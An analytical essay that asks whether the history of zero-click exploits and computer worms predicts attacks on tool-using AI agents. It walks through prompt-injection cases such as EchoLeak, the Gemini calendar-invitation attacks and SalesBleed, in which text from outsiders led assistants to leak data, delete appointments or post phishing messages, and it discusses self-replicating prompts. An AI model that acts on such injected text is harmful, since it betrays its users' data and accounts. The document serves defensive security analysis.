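# What the history of zero-click exploits and worms predicts for attacks on tool-using AI agents

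## The comparison and its terms

A zero-click attack compromises a phone, computer or program without the victim opening, clicking or approving anything. A worm is an attack that spreads from each compromised system to others without the attacker's help. An early example, the Morris worm, spread across the internet in 1988. Security engineers have long records of such attacks and of which defenses stopped them. Companies have now given language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tools to read mail, web pages and files and to act on what they read. As a result, text from strangers reaches software that can send messages and run commands, often with nobody watching. Can we use the history of the older attacks to predict what will happen to this software?

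### An assistant that answers mail

Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, reports gathering 211 definitions of "agent" from Twitter users before settling on a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool-using agent is a model of this kind that can take actions through software, such as sending mail, editing files or running commands.

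Suppose an office manager asks an agent to go through the morning's mail and draft replies to any meeting requests. The model only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox itself. Developers therefore surround it with an ordinary program, the harness, and give the model a written list of tools the harness can operate: list the inbox, open a message, look up the calendar, save a draft. A tool call is model output in an agreed format that names one of these tools and what to apply it to. The harness carries out the call and adds the result, such as the text of a message, to the model's input. The model then produces its next output, perhaps a call to the calendar, and the loop repeats until the drafts are finished.

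A model's context is all the text it has before it when it produces its next output. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists the usual ingredients: the developer's standing instructions, the tools, the history of the exchange and data from outside. The context grows as the agent works, because tool calls add text to it. The developer and the manager wrote all of it at the start, but after a few tool calls most of it may come from people neither of them knows.

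A caterer might email the manager to propose a meeting and include a sentence, meant for any software that reads the message, asking that all replies mention the summer menu. If the manager's drafts to other people then recommend the menu, the sentence has worked as a prompt injection, which is text from an outside party that a model treats as instructions although its user or operator never gave them. This example is merely annoying, but OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a worse one, in which an agent answering overnight email sends the user's bank statements to an attacker. The two cases differ mostly in what the agent can reach. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

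### Instructions and data in one stream

A model might act on the caterer's sentence, but an ordinary mail program would not. It runs the same code whatever words a message contains, because its designers keep the code separate from the data it processes.

The separation of commands from data has often failed. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024), the security technologist Bruce Schneier describes the American telephone network of the 1960s. Commands to the telephone switches travelled along the same path as voices, so anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone could call for free. AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but none of these measures removed the flaw. Signaling System 7, a redesign that became a standard in the 1980s, fixed it by giving commands a separate channel.

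Databases had a similar problem. In an SQL injection (SQL is the language programs use to query databases), a visitor types something into a web form and the database executes it as a command. This problem also has a cure, the parameterised query. The programmer fixes the command in advance and the program sends the visitor's text separately, so the database engine cannot interpret any of that text as a command.

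A language model has no such second channel. Its context is a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model predicts the next token from the ones so far. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never have a complete remedy of the kind that SQL injection has. Developers label who is speaking in the context and add warnings about which parts not to trust, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful practices that create no hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers a reason, based on measurements of how models internally represent the speaker of a passage: a model can treat outside text as if it came from a more trusted speaker, despite its label. The researchers describe the labels as "human-controlled switches in an otherwise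 continuous system" in a passage reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026).

The comparison with databases also hides a difficulty, because a database has no need to act on a visitor's text, whereas people use language models precisely because data changes what they do, a point Schneier on Security also makes. When the caterer's message proposes a meeting on Thursday, the agent should check the calendar, but it should ignore the request about the menu, even though both requests come from the same stranger in the same message. A rule that kept outside text from influencing the agent at all would stop the injection but also prevent the agent from answering mail.

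### What spreads, and through what

A self-replicating prompt is a prompt injection that leads the agent reading it to copy it where other agents will read it. The caterer's sentence would be one if it also led the agent to copy it into the drafts, and the recipients' agents did the same. Only text passes between the hosts, which are the victims' own agents. The argument from history concerns this case. Two similar cases are easy to confuse with it.

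One is malware that uses a language model to choose its attacks on ordinary computers. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a research prototype built around a freely downloadable model that fits on a single graphics processor. The researchers ran it 15 times, according to Fortune (2026). On a simulated network of 33 machines, it reached half the network in about five days through known flaws and misconfigurations. It has never run outside an isolated test network, but David Lie, a University of Toronto professor not directly involved in the study, called the work a "wake-up call" in an interview for *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026).

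In that design, the attacker controls the model, and the victims need not use AI. Guan and colleagues point out that an AI company's filters and refusals do not constrain a model that the attacker runs on captured machines. But the company's training and filters are a main defense for an agent that reads hostile mail. Because the defenses differ, a result about one kind of worm is weak evidence about the other.

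Phishing, the other related attack, uses deceptive text aimed at people. OpenAI likens prompt injection to phishing, which seems fair as far as the deception goes. But a phishing message does nothing until a person reads it and decides to act, and that person may get suspicious or ask a colleague. An agent working through a mailbox can act on an injected instruction without any decision by its user. The distinction is less clear when an agent asks for approval and a misled user grants it. That attack begins with a prompt injection, but it is not zero-click because it needs the user's click.

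### Six premises

People who work on prompt injection already argue from history, but they draw different lessons from it. David C compares it to SQL injection, which researchers described in the 1990s and which peaked around 2010, by which time many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most applications, but does not expect a similar cure. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain*, an essay that Schneier wrote with Oleg Brodt, Elad Feldman and Ben Nassi in February 2026, relies more heavily on the historical comparison. It fits attacks on language models to seven stages modelled on conventional malware campaigns, from first entry through spread to the attacker's final objective. The two demonstrations that the essay describes in detail both lacked the stages of reconnaissance and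 remote control by the attacker.

So one can accept part of the historical comparison and reject the rest. Split into its premises, the argument runs:

1. Agents process untrusted input automatically.
2. That input can redirect their actions.
3. A redirected agent can deliver the same input to others.
4. Each infected agent infects more than one other on average.
5. Attackers have reason to use self-spreading attacks.
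6. The older defenses work for agents at a bearable cost.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough for a zero-click attack on a single agent. Adding premises 3 and 4 turns the attack into a growing outbreak, and premise 5 means there is someone to start it. Premise 6 affects how the outbreak ends. If it is false and the other five are true, predictions based on the older outbreaks will be too optimistic.

Premise 1 would be false if people or fixed rules decided what an agent reads, for example by limiting it to mail from known senders or to the page the user has just opened. Requiring approval before the agent acts does not affect this premise, because the agent has already read the text by then. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes modern agents as long-running processes with broad powers over the systems they run on, which suggests that they read a lot unattended. How many people give an agent access to their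 inbox is a separate question. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, the security writer Miessler forecast in August 2026 that AI would very probably be reading most people's mail and texts by late 2026 or early 2027.

Premise 2 would be false if models reliably kept instructions and data apart, or if a program outside the model prevented outside text from changing what the agent does. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) tried to build the separation into the model. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, and *ASIDE* rotates that list for every token of data, so the same word is represented differently as data than as an instruction. The altered models separated instructions from data substantially better, with no loss of performance, and resisted prompt injection better in standard tests.

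Premise 2 requires only that redirection sometimes works, so better resistance does not make it false. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each test environment against a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.5, a model since superseded. The attack success rate (the share of trials in which an attack reached its set goal) was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with the company's improved safeguards. Anthropic wrote that even 1% is a meaningful risk. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had cut failures sixfold on the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection. Success rates would have to fall close to zero to refute premise 2, but they could refute premise 4 well before that.

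Premise 3 would fail if agents had no way of writing where other agents read, if a person caught the text in each outgoing message, or if the text did not survive being passed on. An agent that passed on a one-line summary of the caterer's message would probably drop the sentence about the menu. Some injections have survived in the laboratory. Researchers demonstrated self-replicating prompts in email assistants with Morris II, and *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, agents in simulations had copied injections into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulations.

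Premise 4 is about the reproduction number, the average number of new infections that one infected host causes when all other hosts are susceptible. An injection that copies itself flawlessly in a test can still have a reproduction number below one, because many of the people an agent writes to may have no agent, or have one whose model doesn't follow the injected instructions. If an injection works on one agent in a hundred, it has to reach more than a hundred others from each agent it infects to bring the number above one. The number depends on the attack, on who runs which agents, and on who writes to whom, so a trial with a handful of identical agents cannot determine it.

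Premise 5 would be false if attackers did better with quiet, single attacks. Miessler expects a worm, but concedes that a mass theft of data would be noticed and lead everyone to change their passwords, while an attacker who carefully used a few stolen passwords could go undetected for much longer. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had not yet seen attackers use prompt injection on a significant scale. Attackers may have no use for the technique, or they may be waiting until enough agents are worth attacking. Only a lasting lack of motive would count against the premise.

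Premise 6 can fail because a defense doesn't work on agents, or because it works only by taking away what people wanted the agent for. A defense can work without keeping every injection out. Schneier on Security recommends assuming that attackers will get in and breaking the attack at a later stage, for example by restricting what the agent may do. How much usefulness the agent loses then depends on how tight the restrictions have to be. David C passes on a simple rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. If the office manager's assistant follows this rule strictly, then once it has opened the caterer's message, it may do only what the manager would let the caterer do. The manager would hardly let the caterer look through the manager's calendar or write to other people in the manager's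 name. The injection therefore fails, but the agent also can't do a good part of the morning's work. Websites didn't have to give up anything comparable to use parameterised queries.

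## Attacks that need no action by the user

Premises 1 and 2 concern a single victim, so we can test them before asking whether attacks spread. Phones provide a longer record than agents because, for well over a decade, they have processed messages from strangers before their owners looked at them.

### What counts as zero-click

In a zero-click attack, the attacker delivers an item, such as a message, a call or an image, to the victim's device or account. Software there processes the item automatically, and that processing is enough for the attack to succeed, so the victim doesn't have to open, click or approve anything. An attack still counts as zero-click if the victim did something earlier that made it possible, such as installing a messaging app, because that wasn't a response to the attacker's item.

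In a one-click attack, the victim has to act on the item, typically by following a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 example in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. A prompt injection in an email led the assistant to collect private data from the user's inbox and put it in a link. The data reached the attacker only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

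Attacks on exposed servers also need no click, because a web server is built to answer requests from anyone on the internet without a person's involvement. The term "zero-click" is useful only for attacks on a device or account whose owner might otherwise have had a chance to refuse.

*iPhone Spyware Can Strike Without a Click, Researchers Warn* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes malicious ads and compromised sites that can infect vulnerable iPhones, sometimes without the user clicking a suspicious link. The strict definition of zero-click excludes these attacks because the user still has to open the page that carries them, although visiting a familiar site that happens to show a malicious ad is not careless.

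### Phone cases since 2015

In July 2015 Joshua Drake of the security company Zimperium disclosed several flaws in Stagefright, the code that Android phones used to play audio and video. A malformed video in a multimedia message could corrupt the phone's memory and run the attacker's code. Zimperium estimated that about 950 million phones were vulnerable. The attack was zero-click in Google's Hangouts, which processed the video on arrival, but not in another messaging app, which processed it only when the owner viewed the message. Google fixed its own code quickly, but most owners had to wait for their phone's manufacturer to pass on the fix. In 2017 Google said it still knew of no confirmed attack on a user through these flaws.

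In 2019, NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the Pegasus spyware, attacked WhatsApp users by exploiting a buffer overflow in the app's voice-call code. In a buffer overflow, a program copies more data into a section of memory than it can hold, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. The attack worked even if nobody answered the call. The Record, a security news site, reports about 1,400 targets. WhatsApp changed its servers and released a corrected app in May 2019, then sued NSO. According to SC Media, NSO was ordered in 2025 to pay $167 million, which a judge later cut to about $4 million.

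The attackers of 2025 needed an exploit chain, a series of flaws used one after another. WhatsApp did not fully check who had sent the messages that synchronize a user's linked devices, so a stranger could make a phone process content from a web address of their choice. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55177* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity of this flaw at only 5.4 out of 10. The flaw mattered because it could be combined with a second one, which let Apple's image-processing code write outside the memory meant for it. The campaign began in late May, Apple patched its flaw on August 20, and WhatsApp published its advisory at the end of August.

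Meta, which owns WhatsApp, told SecurityWeek that it had notified fewer than 200 people. A notification shows only that WhatsApp considered someone a possible target, although SC Media reports the same figure as the number of users compromised. The count could also be too low. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who heads Amnesty International's Security Lab, said the Apple flaw was in a core image library, so the attackers might have reached it through other apps.

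One case from 2026 is clearly zero-click. Mascellino (2026), in *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone*, reports an infection through iMessage, Apple's messaging service. The Hacker News' *Pegasus Zero-Click Spyware Exploit Infects Serbian Student Movement Member's iPhone* (2026) dates the infection to December 2025 and January 2026. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reports that attackers targeted at least 14 people in Serbia with advanced spyware during 2026, including activists and opposition politicians. Some of those attacks may not have been zero-click.

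Two flaws that Apple patched in September 2026 are less clear examples of zero-click attacks. One, in iMessage, was zero-click, but Muncaster (2026), in *Apple Patches CoreGraphics Zero Day Exploited in Attacks*, writes that researchers apparently reported it before any attacker found it. The other was in CoreGraphics, Apple's code for drawing images and PDF files. Apple said that someone may have used it in an "extremely sophisticated attack" on particular people. The severity score in Intruder's *CVE-2026-86950* (2026), an entry on a vulnerability-tracking site, is based on the flaw requiring user interaction. According to The Hacker News' *Apple CoreGraphics PoC Emerges as WhatsApp PDF Checks Hint at Possible Delivery* (2026), the security firm Calif at first suggested that WhatsApp could deliver the malicious file, then removed that statement. Nobody has publicly established that any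 attack using the CoreGraphics flaw was zero-click.

### Why buyers used them sparingly

A single flaw can expose a great many phones, as Stagefright did, but the attackers in the later cases went after between a handful and about 1,400 targets, partly because such attacks are expensive. In January 2019 Zerodium, a company that bought exploits and sold them to governments, offered up to $2 million for a way to take lasting control of an iPhone without a click, and $1.5 million for one that needed a single click. Much of the expense comes from the engineering required after a flaw is found. Calif's researchers could crash unpatched iPhones and Macs two days after Apple's CoreGraphics patch, but they did not demonstrate control of the devices, which takes further work.

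The buyer then has to keep the purchase secret. Each use puts the exploit on someone else's device, where a forensic laboratory or the manufacturer may find it. Once the manufacturer knows about the flaw, it patches it for every customer, and others can use the patch to locate the flaw. Calif worked from a public comparison of Apple's software before and after the patch. The day after the patch, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws known to be exploited and gave federal agencies until October 2 to install the fix. An exploit may last for months if the buyer targets twenty people, but probably only days if the buyer targets a million. It therefore makes sense to save it for dissidents, journalists and officials.

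The public count is consistent with this, though it covers only attacks that somebody noticed. In *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks on iOS*, Fadilpašić (2026) called the CoreGraphics flaw the second such zero-day (a flaw that attackers can use before the manufacturer has a fix) that Apple had patched that year.

Once an exploit is no longer secret, attackers don't need to use it sparingly to keep it hidden, and it still works on phones whose owners haven't updated. Sellers (2026), in *New hacking campaign targets iOS and Android devices through zero-click attacks*, describes a campaign that used flaws that already had patches. INCIBE's *Non-interactive attacks against WhatsApp accounts on iPhones running iOS 16* covers several Italian cases from May 2026 on phones running an operating system first released in 2022. Arghire (2026), in *Telegram,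 WhatsApp Urge Users to Immediately Update Older iPhones*, reports that by early December WhatsApp was logging out users of vulnerable iPhones to make them update. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks* (2026) attributes the wave of attacks to malicious websites and exploit kits (ready-made collections of exploits).

Zero-click attacks are rare and targeted when they use fresh exploits, because the attacker has something expensive to lose. Anyone extending this rule to agents should first check whether the same is true of attacks on them.

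### Mail, invitations and web forms

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes it as the first known use of a prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in production. The injected instruction arrived in an email from an outsider that looked like normal business correspondence. Copilot answers questions by searching the user's mail and files and adding what it finds to its context. If the search brought in the attacker's email, the instruction could lead Copilot to put confidential material in a web request that ended up at the attacker's server. Microsoft's classifier for spotting such instructions missed this one.

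In the researchers' early version of the attack, Copilot's answer contained a link with the data in it, and the user had to click the link. In the finished version, the program that displayed Copilot's answer automatically sent the request carrying the data. The model did much the same thing in both versions, and ordinary software around it removed the need for a click.

Microsoft fixed the service on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on June 11, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both entries state that an attack requires no action by the user.

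*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) tested a wider range of effects in attacks on three assistants built on Google's Gemini models: the web application, the mobile application and Google Assistant. The researchers put injected text where a stranger can easily place it, such as the title of a calendar invitation or the subject line of an email. When the user asked about upcoming events or recent mail, the text entered the assistant's context. The assistants then deleted appointments, disclosed email subjects, started a video stream of the user or opened the windows of a connected apartment. Some of these effects occurred only after the user sent another ordinary message.

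The researchers used only their own accounts and homes, so nobody outside the team was affected. They reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Before publication, Google added confirmation prompts for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of injected text. Google called the techniques theoretical in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks on working products.

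The most recent case is SalesBleed, a set of flaws in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with a company's customer records. The research group Zenity Labs disclosed the flaws on September 24, 2026. An attacker could pose as a prospective customer on a public web form, without logging in, and the text they entered went straight into the customer database. Poireault (2026) explains in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that an agent processing the entry later could be led to look up other records and leak company names and deal sizes. 三村 (2026) adds in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* that the agent could also post phishing messages in Slack, a workplace chat service. Zenity reported the flaws in June, and Salesforce completed the fix on August 18. Poireault mentions no victims.

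In 2025 the company Noma Security found ForcedLeak, an earlier way to steal customer data from Agentforce through injected text. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives its severity as 9.4. Salesforce took back control of an expired web domain that an attacker could have bought, and it began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses. Willison describes the list as a way to keep the agent from producing links to untrusted sites. SalesBleed got data past this control. Both repairs aimed to stop data from leaving, but strangers could still put text in front of the agent through the form, which is designed to accept text from them.

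Itay Ravia, who heads the team that found EchoLeak, told The Hacker News (2025) that ForcedLeak was a variant of the same attack. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, and traces all four attacks to one flaw.

### When the user asks for a summary

"Zero-click" is arguably a generous label for these demonstrations, because the victim still has to use the assistant. Reddy and Gujral assume that the victim will at least occasionally ask Copilot something. Nassi and colleagues acknowledge that their attack could be called one-click, since the user must ask about meetings or mail. They call it "1/2-click" because people ask such questions several times a day without any prompting from the attacker.

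Whether the attack is zero-click depends on who selected the attacker's item. Suppose the office manager tells the agent to summarize the morning's mail. The manager has not opened the caterer's message, may not know it exists, and has no chance to find it suspicious before the agent reads it. The attack is zero-click, though it is delayed until the manager's next request. If the manager instead sees the caterer's message in the inbox and asks for a summary of it, the manager has effectively opened it, and the attack no longer meets the definition. Few people, however, would guess that asking for a summary could be riskier than reading the message themselves.

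SalesBleed can be zero-click or not, depending on how a company uses its agent. Zenity and Poireault call it zero-click, but Antipov (2026) reports in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that the injected text sat in the database until an employee asked the AI to process the record. An employee who picks out that record has in effect opened it. If the company has its agent process all new entries automatically, the same flaw becomes zero-click without any change by the attacker. Whether Stagefright was zero-click similarly depended on the messaging app.

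An attack on an agent that runs on a schedule clearly needs no action by the user. If the agent goes through the inbox at six every morning, its user may be asleep when the attack succeeds. Like an exposed server, such an agent runs with nobody present to refuse anything, but it acts with one person's access to mail and files. Nassi and colleagues expected fully zero-click attacks on software that runs a model whenever data arrives, and gave Apple's automatic notification summaries as an example.

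Whether an agent runs automatically or waits for a user's question affects the timing of an attack more than its danger. Malicious text sent to an automatic agent takes effect on arrival or at the next scheduled run. If the agent waits for a question, the text takes effect when the user next asks one. Confirmation prompts can help in both cases if the agent must stop before the harmful step and the person asked to confirm understands the request.

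### Skill, reliability and traces

Nassi and colleagues rated how practical their attacks were on six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. Their attacker has a computer science graduate's skills (2) and an ordinary laptop (3), can strike at any time (3), knows the victim's email address (2), needs less than a day to prepare (3) and relies on something the user often does (2). The average is 2.5, and they class scores of 2.4 or more as "very likely". Removing the need for any user action would raise the average only slightly, to 2.67. An attack requiring equipment that only established spyware makers have, such as Pegasus, would score 0 for equipment.

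The researchers also estimated the score with their recommended defenses in place. It falls to 7/6, about 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which an attack is rated "moderately likely". This estimate rests on their judgment that an attacker would then need doctoral-level expertise, a cluster of processors and several months of preparation. If preparation took less than a month, the score would be 1.33 and the attack would be rated "moderately likely". They did not measure how long a capable attacker would need against the defended product.

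EchoLeak suggests that not just anyone can carry out these attacks, since specialists had to find a way around each of several protections in Copilot. The calendar attacks were simpler, at least partly because Google's protections were ineffective or not yet in place. Even so, neither project took anything close to the resources needed for an iPhone exploit.

An attacker also loses less when an attack on an agent is discovered. Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak reached every customer at once, which is better than most Android owners could expect in 2015. But the attacker can reword the text or look for another way to get data out, as the two Agentforce flaws show, and Nassi and colleagues point out that an attacker can reach more victims just by sending more invitations. The economic restraint that kept fresh phone exploits rare is mostly missing for agents, so we shouldn't predict that attacks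 on them will stay few and targeted because those on phones did.

Injected text is less reliable than a good memory exploit, which partly offsets this advantage. A good exploit for a memory flaw can work on most phones that run the affected software versions, while injected text may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. In an appendix to the longer paper behind *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier and colleagues write that the calendar attack can take effect whenever the user asks about events but "isn't guaranteed" to. The attack also depends on whether the victim's calendar automatically accepts invitations from strangers. Nassi and colleagues report what they achieved but give no success rate over many attempts. Unreliability is a serious drawback for someone who wants to spy on one particular minister, but it may not matter to someone who can write to ten thousand people.

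Attacks on phones and agents also leave evidence in different places. Investigators can examine an infected phone. The Citizen Lab, for example, concluded with high confidence that Pegasus had infected the phone of Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade. Apple also warns people it believes are targets. When an agent is attacked, the provider holds much of the evidence. ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's research agent that OpenAI fixed in early August 2025, let attackers extract data from a connected mailbox by sending a crafted email. The request that carried the data came from OpenAI's servers, so it could be missing from the records of both the user's browser and the user's employer. An EchoLeak victim would have seen what looked like a broken image.

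The injected message may stay in the mailbox or database, but only someone who knows to look for it could find it later. The lack of known victims is therefore weaker evidence of safety for agents than for phones. Microsoft's finding that nobody had exploited EchoLeak deserves more weight, since Microsoft runs the service and can inspect records its customers cannot.

### Premises 1 and 2

Premise 1, that agents process untrusted input automatically, is true of agents that run on a schedule or process every new entry. It was true in a weaker form of assistants such as Copilot and Gemini in 2025. They began reading only after the user asked a routine question, but software chose the items to read, and these could include the attacker's text. Having to ask first does little to protect users who ask their assistant about their mail every day.

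Premise 2 doesn't need this qualification, because separate groups of researchers have used text from outsiders to redirect products from Microsoft, Google, Salesforce and OpenAI. The companies treated the results as flaws to fix. Their fixes stopped the reported attacks, but within about a year Salesforce needed a second fix, for an agent that still read what strangers typed into the same kind of form.

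## What makes an attack a worm

An attacker using EchoLeak would have had to message each victim separately, because a compromised assistant did not send the attack on to anyone else. The operators of Pegasus had to do the same. A worm spreads by having each compromised machine attack others, and under premise 3, compromised agents might do this too.

### Four conditions

Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, defines a worm as a program that can run independently and "propagate a fully working version of itself" to other machines. That takes four things:

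1. A way in. The attack has to reach the host, for example as a message, a file or a network request.
2. Execution. Something on the host has to act on what arrived.
3. New hosts. The running attack needs a way to find more victims.
4. A faithful enough copy. Whatever reaches those victims must be able to do all of this again.

*A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) sorts worms along similar lines, by how they find targets, how they travel and what starts them running. A worm that fails any one condition stops spreading. In 1988, for instance, staff at Purdue University found that creating a directory with a particular name stopped the Morris worm from installing itself on a machine.

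An attack doesn't have to do damage to be a worm. Weaver and colleagues write that most worms up to 2003 had either no payload (code that does something besides spreading) or one that didn't work. A worm can still spread when its payload has a bug, but a bug in the spreading code usually stops it.

A worm can depend on its victims' clicks, so not every worm is zero-click. Weaver and colleagues rank worms by what starts them. The slowest depend on persuading a person to run them. Worms that start when someone does something unrelated, such as logging in, are faster, and those that start with a scheduled process, such as a software updater, are faster still. The fastest exploit a service that is always running.

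Agents fit this ranking fairly well. An assistant that reads the attacker's email when its user asks a routine question belongs with the worms that start at login. An agent that reads the inbox at six every morning belongs with the scheduled processes. An agent that handles each message as it arrives is close to the fastest group.

### Outbreaks from 1988 to 2003

Robert T. Morris, a Cornell student, released the Morris worm on November 2, 1988. The worm found new hosts in files on each infected machine that listed other machines, some of which let that machine's users in without a password. It broke in by using this passwordless access, guessing passwords or exploiting flaws in two common network programs. One of the flaws resembles prompt injection because a mail program in testing mode accepted commands where a recipient's address belonged.

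The worm contained no destructive code, but it brought machines to a halt because copies of it piled up. A new copy usually checked whether the machine already had one, but one in seven skipped the check and kept running. The load on one machine at the University of Utah reached 100, when a load below 10 was normal. Machines at the University of Pennsylvania logged 210 attempted infections in twelve hours, but none succeeded because the machines didn't have the flaws the worm exploited.

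Nobody counted the infected computers. GAO (1989), the auditing office of the US Congress, traced the usual figure of 6,000 to an estimate that the worm had infected a tenth of MIT's machines. Somebody then applied that share to the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 computers were infected and that losses were between $100,000 and $10 million. Most sites had removed the worm after two days.

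Melissa and ILOVEYOU found their victims in address books. Melissa appeared on March 26, 1999, in a Word document that seemed to come from a colleague or friend. If the recipient opened the document, Melissa mailed itself to the first 50 addresses on the recipient's list. CERT (1999), an emergency center that the US government had set up after the Morris worm, received first-hand reports from more than 300 organizations, covering over 100,000 computers. Melissa's author, David L. Smith, acknowledged that it caused more than $80 million in damage (U.S. Department of Justice, *Creator of Melissa Computer Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison*, 2002).

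ILOVEYOU followed on May 4, 2000, and mailed itself to everyone in the victim's address book. Brock (2000), of GAO, told a Senate subcommittee in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* that CERT had received reports involving more than 420,000 hosts by 6 p.m. that day. The worm also overwrote picture and music files. Early damage estimates ran from $100 million to over $10 billion, and Brock said GAO had no basis for choosing among them. At least 14 versions appeared, and some got past filters that looked for the original message.

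Both worms needed a person to open an attachment, which protected some organizations. The US Commerce and Justice departments received many infected messages, but suspicious employees opened few of them. Elsewhere, enough people opened the attachments for the worms to spread. A worm that sends itself to hundreds of people from each infected computer can spread even if most of them ignore it.

Code Red spread without a click or an address book. It picked internet addresses at random and attacked web servers running Microsoft's software. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) reports more than 359,000 infected computers in less than 14 hours on July 19, 2001, with over 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. An earlier version started its random-number generator from the same value on every machine, so each copy worked through the same list of addresses, a flaw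 the later version corrected.

Code Red did little harm to the machines it infected, and its author had set it to stop spreading at midnight. Even so, Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*, cite an estimate that cleaning up after this worm and its later strains cost more than $2.6 billion.

The Slammer worm, which spread on January 25, 2003, attacked Microsoft's database software and fit in a single network packet. An infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it infected at least 75,000 hosts, and more than 90% of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes. Slammer had no payload, but its traffic led to canceled flights and disabled cash machines and an emergency call center's terminals. The worm's author made two programming mistakes in the code that chose targets,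 and every copy contained both.

Moore and colleagues concluded that fast worms would be standard tools for attackers and that even rarely used software could now support an outbreak. They were right about rarely used software. Only about 12,000 computers were vulnerable to the Witty worm of 2004, and it infected most of them in about 45 minutes, according to CAIDA, a network-measurement group. But outbreaks as fast as Slammer's did not become routine.

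### Samy, WannaCry and Shai-Hulud

In October 2005 Samy Kamkar put a script in his profile on the social network MySpace. The site tried to strip scripts out of what users wrote, but this one got through. When a logged-in user looked at the profile, the user's browser ran the script, which added Kamkar as a friend and copied itself into the user's profile, where the next visitors would run it. By Kamkar's count it reached more than a million accounts in about 20 hours. MySpace took the site offline to remove it. The worm spread entirely through text that people had asked to see and that their browsers treated as code. It stole nothing and didn't install anything on their computers.

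WannaCry, which began spreading on May 12, 2017, combined a worm with extortion, as Weaver and colleagues had anticipated in 2003. It encrypted victims' files and demanded a few hundred dollars in bitcoin. It spread using an attack on Windows file sharing that the US National Security Agency had developed and an anonymous group had published a month before. Europol estimated over 200,000 victims in about 150 countries within days, and hospitals in England canceled thousands of appointments. The worm checked for a certain web address before doing anything else, and most copies stopped when the security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered it. The ransom payments totaled roughly $140,000, a tiny fraction of the damage.

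Shai-Hulud is a worm that spreads through npm, a public registry from which JavaScript programmers install packages of ready-made code. The campaign first appeared in September 2025, according to IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026), which reports findings by the incident-response firm Sygnia. The attackers take over the account or release process of someone who maintains a popular package, often by phishing, and publish a poisoned release. Installing it automatically runs a script that searches the machine for passwords and keys. If any of these can be used to publish other packages, the worm poisons those packages too.

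CISA put the first wave at more than 500 packages, and a larger one followed that November. Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, writes that such worms went from novel to ordinary in 2026. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, describes the wave that August. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, gave a count more than three times as high. Eleven days later, Antipov (2026), in *Червь Shai-Hulud добрался до npm*, put the count at 444. None of these figures is a count of infected computers. The two billion figure is the affected packages' total monthly installs, many of which would have fetched a clean release.

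The worm also comes back. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that a known version appeared in four npm releases in September 2026 after an absence of 111 days. IntelFusions warns that companies can reinfect themselves by restoring a cleaned system from their own poisoned packages.

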